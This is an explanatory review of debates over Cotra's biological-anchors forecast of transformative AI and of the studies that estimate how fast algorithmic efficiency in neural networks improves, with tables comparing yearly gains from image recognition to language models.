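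He also tested the assumption of steady savings against the past. If the computation required halves every two or three years, then the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He thought this plainly false. The example is evidence against a constant exchange rate between old and new algorithms. But if new ideas save more computation than the steady rate allows, transformative AI should arrive earlier than Cotra's model predicts.

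Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had attributed to the report an assumption it didn't make. Cotra had written that somebody might well reach transformative AI in a way that needed less computation, including one unrelated to modern machine learning. Karnofsky also said he would take an argument based on power consumption seriously if AI had improved systematically as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and no better measure were available. He would then want to know when AI would reach the power consumption of a human brain. He thought AI had this kind of record with computation but not with electricity.

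Shulman defended the emphasis on computation by pointing to what has driven past progress in AI. The computation available to researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. He cited studies that compare old and new programs on old and new hardware, and read them as showing that hardware contributed more than software, especially since some software advances required better hardware. A forecaster should therefore model computation, labour and time, but put the most effort into computation.

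Chess experiments that Christiano commissioned suggest that a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did by using modern software, or more than 1,000 times less by using modern hardware. For the 2015 standard of play, though, modern software would save more than modern hardware.

Kosoy objected that Shulman's growth figures aren't conclusive, because labour determines how fast algorithms improve. Even a constant number of researchers would keep producing better algorithms, so a forecaster who treats labour as nearly constant can't treat algorithms as constant too. Shulman answered that he was relying on the studies as well as the growth rates. Still, studies of past progress can at best show that computation has been a good guide on average, which leaves open how much computation the last step will take.

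Christiano's main reply was about the track record of such forecasts. In his title, Yudkowsky calls them a trick that never works, and his first example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in a 1988 book that the brain's computing power was about 10^13 operations per second. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano took him to expect the main effects of AI somewhere between those dates. Kokotajlo pointed to a passage in the same book about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028.

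Christiano added that anyone who says a method has failed should compare it with the alternatives available at the time, and that forecasts resembling the biological anchors seemed to have done relatively well. Moravec's dates look better in 2026 than they did when the two men argued about them. Cotra's median of about 2050 has held up less well and, according to Astral Codex Ten, is no longer plausible. One forecast from 1988 is weak evidence for or against a method, particularly as Moravec compared AI with a running brain and left out the computation needed for training.

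### The estimate as an upper bound

Karnofsky thought the report was most useful for bounding the date of transformative AI, not for pinpointing it. If brute-force training with roughly the methods of 2020 would work, then by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper route. The computation that brute force requires is therefore a soft upper limit on what people will need. Cotra had reasoned similarly, but she also listed things that could cause delays, such as a shortage of suitable data. She expected her model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years and too low for the distant future, when people would have had more time to find a different path.

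Yudkowsky replied that the computation a method would need is an upper bound only if the method would work, and he suspected that this one wouldn't. If engineers enlarged the exact GPT design to Cotra's brain-sized scale and trained it with the gradient descent of the time, he expected its error to level off not far beyond GPT-3. It might perform as well as he imagined GPT-4 would, but not much better. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design would probably work, given decades to improve the methods and the training environments.

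Later models are much more capable than GPT-4, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's version. But their training also included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and many other changes in method, so they don't test Yudkowsky's prediction about the unchanged recipe.

Yudkowsky's post is an imagined dialogue in which the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy accuses him of inconsistency. The character argues that if the 2020 methods would work with the estimated amount of computation, then the estimate is an upper bound and the true date is probably earlier. If they wouldn't work, then Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the estimated date too late. Yudkowsky conceded that this objection was partly fair and restated his view as two separate claims: the biological method provides very little information about dates, and his own understanding of AI, which doesn't depend on that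 method, suggests that Cotra's dates are too late.

Some participants in the later discussion of Karnofsky's reply tried to defend at least the evolution anchor as an upper bound, arguing that even an absurdly high bound should affect a forecast. Suppose that about 10^41 FLOP would certainly be enough, and that today's largest runs are 20 orders of magnitude smaller. A forecaster who knows nothing else and spreads the probability evenly would give each further factor of ten a 5% chance of being the one that suffices. If the bound were 40 orders of magnitude away, each would get only 2.5%.

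A critic replied that the probability shouldn't be spread evenly. The critic argued that simulated evolution would still be hopeless with four more orders of magnitude of computation, and that savings of 10 or 20 orders of magnitude nearly always come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, whose computing needs are unrelated to those of the original. The defender answered that in computer science, a slow solution often means that a much faster one exists. That is a reasonable but weak starting point for someone with no other information, and most people in this dispute think they know something more specific about neural networks.

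The long-horizon estimate of 10^38 FLOP would be a tighter bound, but it depends directly on whether gradient descent keeps working at that scale. Cotra gave an 80% chance that this much computation would be enough, though she could see how someone might put the chance closer to one in three.

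## How the pace of algorithmic progress is measured

Cotra had to assume how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Several attempts to measure that rate have produced central estimates ranging from a factor of about 1.6 a year to a factor of about 60 a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things.

Most of the studies discussed here try to estimate the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method reaches some result, such as a certain error rate, with training compute C. If a new method reaches the same result with compute C/f(C), its compute-equivalent gain is f(C). Writing the gain as a function of C allows it to vary with scale, although most of the estimates below assume it is constant.

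Researchers often report progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. A halving time of h months means that efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, which is about 1.7 for 16 months and 2.8 for 8 months. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 a year. These differences compound, so over ten years a 16-month halving time reduces the required compute by a factor of about 180, and an 8-month halving time reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

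### Matching an old result with less compute

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used the most direct method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained popular image-recognition networks and measured the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which set the record in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

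The saving came from later networks needing fewer passes through the training data and fewer operations per pass. AlexNet's creators had made about 90 passes. If they had stopped after 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Over seven years, that difference lowers the yearly factor only from about 1.7 to 1.6.

The choice of target matters much more. By 2019, AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach, and older methods could often reach it with moderately more compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that a harder target makes algorithms look more important, because early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match recent ones. This method can give rates that differ by about a factor of ten, depending on the benchmark and threshold. Hernandez and Brown's own comparison of translation systems illustrates the problem.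 A 2017 system matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, or nearly 4 times less per year.

### Fitting one formula to many models

Researchers can collect results from many models instead of choosing a single target, estimate how much of the improvement came from additional compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual in economics, the growth in output not due to more labour and capital. A residual also includes the effects of anything else the analysts left out, such as better data or more favourable ways of running a test.

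*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this approach to ImageNet. It estimated that the compute required halves every nine months, which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, so the yearly factor could be as high as 8 or as low as 1.4.

They also divided the credit for past improvement using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Algorithms and compute were about equally important. Most of the algorithmic gains were in compute efficiency, with fewer in data efficiency. Critics who complain that neural networks need too many examples are mainly concerned with data, so rapid progress in compute efficiency doesn't directly address their complaint.

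In 2021, Dorner measured something closer to their complaint, the amount of experience reinforcement learning programs needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated movement tasks. He found that this amount halved every 5 to 18 months. But those programs learned narrow tasks, and many were very inefficient to begin with.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to language models. They began with a scaling law that gives a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

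L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. Ho and colleagues represented progress by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time. For example, a network with one billion parameters in 2020 might perform like one with two billion parameters in 2016.

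They obtained a halving time in three steps:

1. They fitted the formula to models of different sizes and dates, which gave a growth rate for effective parameters and another for effective data.
2. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so they added the two growth rates to get the growth rate of effective compute.
3. They converted that rate into a halving time. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for instance, the compute required would halve every 8 months.

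The researchers compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same central estimate as the preprint, a halving time of about 8 months, but a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the preprint's narrower interval and makes the rate seem much better known than it is.

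Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues warned against taking this number literally, because nothing in their data showed a gain that large. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with nearly as much compute as was used in 2023, so there is no old model to compare with the new ones.

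The study also leaves out much of what people now use language models for, because it covers only pre-training and measures how well a model predicts text. Ho told CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, that the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics, which developers can tune models to perform.

### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

Compute and algorithms improved during the same years, which creates a statistical problem for all these fits. If every new model is both larger and better designed than the last, the data contain little information about which change helped.

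*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that comparing companies within the same year doesn't necessarily solve this. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given date. But some companies are ahead, and they know it when they decide how much compute and data to use.

If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data. It therefore overstates how much extra data helps. Too little of the improvement over time is then attributed to algorithms, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low.

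The bias can also go the other way. A company with excellent methods may lead the market with a modest dataset, while weaker competitors use enormous ones to keep up. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, so the formula overestimates how much algorithms contributed.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed companies differ.

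He also has some evidence that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress. They estimated β, the exponent for data, at about 0.04, while controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed have put it at about 0.37. Their method divides the improvement per year by this exponent, so if 0.37 is right and nothing else changes, their rate is too high by a factor of about nine. A halving time of 8 months would become six years, or a gain of about 12% a year, which is much slower than Moore's law.

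Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a ninefold correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues generally left E out of their fits. E is the error that no amount of data can remove. Without E, a formula needs a smaller exponent to match a curve that flattens out. But omitting E also shrinks the estimated improvement per year, so the ratio between the two can stay about the same. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to their halving times.

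More direct evidence also suggests that the rate is higher than 12% a year. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He calculates that this implies algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. One comparison on one test isn't conclusive, particularly if OpenAI used larger models to produce training data for the small one.

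Whitfill's objection still applies to almost any estimate that relies on models companies chose to build. He recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data from cases where something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute people used.

### One scale for many tests

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one record that covers a longer period. They gave each model a capability value and each test a difficulty value, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

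To separate algorithms from compute, the researchers described each model's capability as

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, such as the four original LLaMA models. Within a family, the methods don't change, so the differences should come from compute. This avoids part of the problem that Whitfill described.

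The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

This figure depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. Using LLaMA 2 gives fourfold progress a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute improves performance less, so more of the observed improvement must come from algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't say why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. Including the uncertainty within each family, their estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

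They also estimated k from every model with a known training compute, which put progress at only 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. They expect this to be too low, because larger models also tend to have better algorithms, so the method counts gains from algorithms as gains from compute. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20 times a year. All these results come from nearly the same data, so the choice of statistical method alone can change the answer by a factor of seven.

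### Catching up with an existing capability

Much higher estimates come from measuring catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that a given amount of training compute can produce.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025), Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from an index that averages about ten tests. For each of several score thresholds, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. He took the slope of a line through those models as the rate of progress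 at that threshold.

The median slope corresponded to a factor of 16 per year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher considered most informative was 57, which he rounded to 60. After considering other evidence as well, he made an overall estimate of about 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. At that pace, the compute required would fall about 40-fold in a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists smaller gains for other comparisons within the Qwen family, roughly 1 to 10 times a year at a fixed amount of compute, including two related cases with little improvement over three months.

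A critic objected that Scher's result depended on a few inefficient models. Meta and xAI were widely believed to have made up for weaker methods by using huge amounts of compute for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, so later models could easily beat these two on efficiency. The critic also thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. At one threshold, the slope implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year.

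Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models were responsible for the result, but still considered the drop significant and preferred the median.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher then predicted that a year later somebody would match it with about 20 times less compute, and the critic predicted about 13 times less. Both thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about how far to trust the method and what to call what it measures.

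The critic had good reason to think Scher's figures overstate algorithmic progress. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so they use more inference compute to match scores that older models reached with more training.

Scher's method is also vulnerable to errors in the compute estimates. It selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so a single figure that is much too low can set the trend, while most figures that are too high have no effect. An early version of his analysis put algorithmic progress at about 200-fold per year, largely because of a few mistaken entries.

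Ho and colleagues had tried much the same approach in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They found that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and considered the method unreliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about five times less compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would give an implausible factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

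Even without these errors, catch-up should usually be faster than frontier progress. Followers know that the goal is achievable and often have some idea how the leader did it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The usual figures include the small model's training compute but not the larger model's.

Ho points out that distillation doesn't help in the same way at the frontier. A company whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can use it to train a similar model with less compute, but can't expect distillation to produce a more capable model with another 10^25 FLOP. Frontier progress is therefore the relevant quantity for judging whether current methods could reach transformative AI. Catch-up progress matters more for how soon other companies could follow.

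### Repeating an old training run

Experiments avoid some of the problems with comparing commercial models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without important innovations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the rate of progress depends on the size of the training run. Their results imply that algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year at 10^18 FLOP, and 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP if the trends continue up to that scale.

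Competitions also provide evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each record comes with a description of the changes that achieved it.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used these records to estimate progress since GPT-2. With the data and model size fixed, the compute required had fallen about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. Better data and better use of it contributed roughly another factor of ten, which raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. That higher estimate depends on uncertain information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

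The competition also provides a way to check whether FLOP counts leave out important savings. Engineers can shorten a training run without reducing the number of operations, for example by keeping the chips busy more of the time. Gundlach estimated that such changes produced only about a 1.1-fold improvement between 2024 and 2026. He estimated a roughly twofold improvement between 2019 and 2024, but the figures for that period are very rough.

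Some of the winning tricks probably work only for small models or for this particular contest. The rules also exclude methods that need a larger network to be useful, so the speedrun may miss some of the most important progress. The two MIT estimates of 1.6 times a year also agree less closely than they appear to. For 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the experiments suggest a total gain of 2.9-fold and the speedrun suggests 6.8-fold.

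### The cost of running a model

Companies can also make trained models cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the most advanced models. Part of the decline came from cheaper chips and competition between companies. After restricting the comparison to open models, which many companies can offer, and adjusting for hardware prices, the paper attributed a decline by a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

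This is close to the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, but neither figure is evidence for the other. A company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, and can make training look more efficient by having the model reason for longer when it answers.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined an inference estimate of about 3.2× a year with three estimates from training. He relied mainly on the inference figure because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed supply of chips could run. His combined estimate is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

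### Comparing the estimates

The table gives each result as the factor by which the required compute falls in a year. The ranges aren't directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others show how the result changes with the method.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
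| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training for image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a general capability score | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a general capability score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Experiments on innovations of 2012–2023 | 1.6–2.2 | depends on scale |
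| Gundlach | Training a small GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running open models | 3 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Combined estimate, mainly for running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal estimate for all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The lower figures mostly come from pre-training or narrow tasks such as image recognition. The higher ones come from tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, where specially chosen training data and reinforcement learning can greatly improve results. A method that makes a model much better at mathematics may hardly affect how well it predicts Wikipedia text, so measured progress can be fast on one test and slow on the other.

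Post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning, is the largest gap in this evidence. Companies publish little about the compute they use for it, so even studies that include models with extensive post-training mostly count only pre-training compute. Ho lists estimates that individual post-training techniques are usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and that early reasoning models gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Those are one-time gains, and nobody knows how often to expect another. The only yearly rate he lists for post-training is an informal figure from Anthropic of threefold a year, which the company did not explain.

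If pre-training and post-training each became three times as efficient every year, and the gains multiplied, the total gain would be ninefold a year. Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all training compute increases about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his estimate might change from one day to the next. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, the main dashboard of Epoch AI, where Ho works, gave a growth rate of 5 times a year for the training compute of leading language models, but none for the efficiency of their software.

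For pre-training alone, a forecaster can reasonably start from a factor of 2 to 3 per year, since the experiments and the statistical fits both give figures near that range. For all of training, the rate is probably higher, but the case for any particular number is weak. Forecasts of when someone will first build transformative AI shouldn't use the catch-up figures of 16 to 60, because those include savings that become available only after a more capable model exists.

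## Which changes produced the efficiency gains

The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies an efficiency gain of roughly 22,000-fold in about a decade. That gain could come from many small savings or a few large ones. Ho has since become suspicious of such numbers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At his best guess of tenfold progress a year, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look very different.

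### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments called ablations. They varied one component at a time in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each block of computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
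| Training with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Representing the order of tokens by rotations instead of fixed wave patterns | 1.44 |
| A newer nonlinear function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the training steps | less than 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply as forecasters usually assume. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from an older network design, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each part of a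 modern car by replacing it with the Model T version would therefore overestimate how much that part had contributed.

They then included rough estimates from other research for improvements they couldn't test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total gain is about 76-fold, which is too small by a factor of 290.

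### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gains come from improvements that save more compute at larger scales. To test this, they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design before the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they subtracted the error that no model could avoid and fitted a power law to the rest, in which error falls as C^(−α) as compute C grows.

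The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. A larger exponent means extra compute reduces the error faster, so the gap between the designs widens with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, the fitted curves imply a factor of 77. "Retro" transformers, with the four later changes undone, had an exponent of 0.089. Those changes therefore slightly reduced the compute needed to train transformers at every size but hardly affected how well they scale.

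A difference in exponents has a strange effect on measured progress. Suppose that the old method's avoidable error is a × C^(−α) and the new method's is b × C^(−β), with β larger than α. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs an amount C′ that gives the same error:

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

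The first factor is constant, so the gain grows as C^(1−α/β). If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2. The compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.2 is about 1.33. Efficiency measured against the old method would then rise about 33% a year, even if algorithms have not improved since the switch.

In this calculation, C is the compute the old method would need. If instead the new method's budget grows 4.1-fold a year, the exponent becomes β/α − 1, or 0.25, and the apparent progress is 42% a year.

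Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get larger every year but never change in design. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. The growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't belong in a forecast of how much more efficient today's methods will become, because the scaling law of transformers already includes it.

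Statistical estimates usually can't detect this effect. In their 2025 study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues recognized that the rate of progress might differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, but they had too little data to test this and assumed it didn't.

### Correcting the balance between model size and data

The other scale-dependent step was a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and dataset should grow about equally, each becoming roughly 3.2 times as large with the same increase in compute. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla,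 after which the rule is named. Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan's use of small models, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much efficiency developers would gain by switching to it from the older rule. Their formula gives a gain of only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7x at 10^23. They don't know how many developers followed the older rule, so the actual gains may have been smaller.

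Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it mattered little before training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

### How far the reconstruction depends on extrapolation

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, their curves imply the following gains over LSTMs:

- 352-fold from the switch to transformers with Kaplan's balance of size and data
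- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6-fold from everything else, most of it from mixture-of-experts networks

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Because the factors multiply, the researchers calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the two scale-dependent steps together account for 88%. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times their total.

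However, nobody has trained an LSTM with anything close to 10^22 FLOP. By Ho's account, the final experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into very large errors in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP and gave a total of more than 20,000. The two large steps accounted for most of the gain in every case they tried, so that finding is much more secure than the total.

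A better-tuned LSTM could also weaken the result. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than the one-layer version they used. But they found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that untried settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

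Other evidence suggests they underestimated the importance of scale. They treated mixture-of-experts networks as giving a constant twofold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The estimates differ considerably, but both papers found that the saving grows with compute.

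Scale dependence is a less certain explanation for the eight-month halving time. A commenter on Byrnes's analysis pointed out that the data behind that estimate include models of many sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should in principle find no progress. The commenter conceded that compute and date are so closely linked in the data that the results are very noisy.

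### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, relied heavily on these experiments but also tried to include changes that they leave out. He divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- **Core algorithm.** This covers network designs, optimizers and similar changes. Apart from the transformer itself and the proper tuning of it, Byrnes guesses that these have produced less than a tenfold saving since 2018, or about 30% a year.
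- **Long context.** The original transformer needed impractical amounts of memory to process long texts. Later versions of its attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, store much less. Byrnes considers these changes very important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- **Hardware-specific optimization.** Engineers rewrite software to keep particular chips busy, or use numbers with fewer digits. This might make a careless early program 20 times as fast, but there is a limit, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
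- **Data.** Companies pay experts to write training examples, filter out bad text, and use distillation.
- **Changes that aren't savings.** Byrnes includes reasoning models, training on human preferences, and the ability to handle images here.

His figure for the core algorithm is a guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. He first put it at three- to fivefold, then raised it after readers objected. One of them listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A member of that team replied that the techniques came after mid-2023, when their study ends.

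As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that a nanochat model trained for about $73 scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests (quoted in Willison 2026). The training cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, hardware-specific optimization for 2.5, and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but so do many other combinations. For example, Gundlach estimates that the cost of a FLOP fell about 11-fold between the chips used for GPT-2 in 2019 and those available in 2024, which would leave a gain of about 55-fold for the other three factors instead of 100-fold. The nanochat result is therefore consistent with Byrnes's account, but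 it doesn't establish how much each kind of progress contributed.

### Amodei's higher estimate

Dario Amodei gives a much higher estimate in a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes. He guesses that progress is now about fourfold a year, whereas his team's published estimate in 2020 was 1.68-fold. He writes that every leading company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x, and a very few of about 10x.

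Byrnes finds this hard to reconcile with the public record. He takes Amodei to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, while the known changes to the transformer add up to perhaps tenfold. He suspects that some progress gets counted twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time. It then buys many more, which are harder to coordinate, so the figure falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call the recovery a 1.5-fold gain. But the company's compute figures already include the new chips, whose full benefit depends on that recovery, so multiplying the growth in compute by 1.5 would count the recovery twice.

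Public figures suggest that much of this work only offsets new difficulties. One of Byrnes's commenters collected figures on how much of their theoretical speed chips achieved in training. The share was 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. The highest figure was 55%, so utilization varied by less than a factor of two over about six years.

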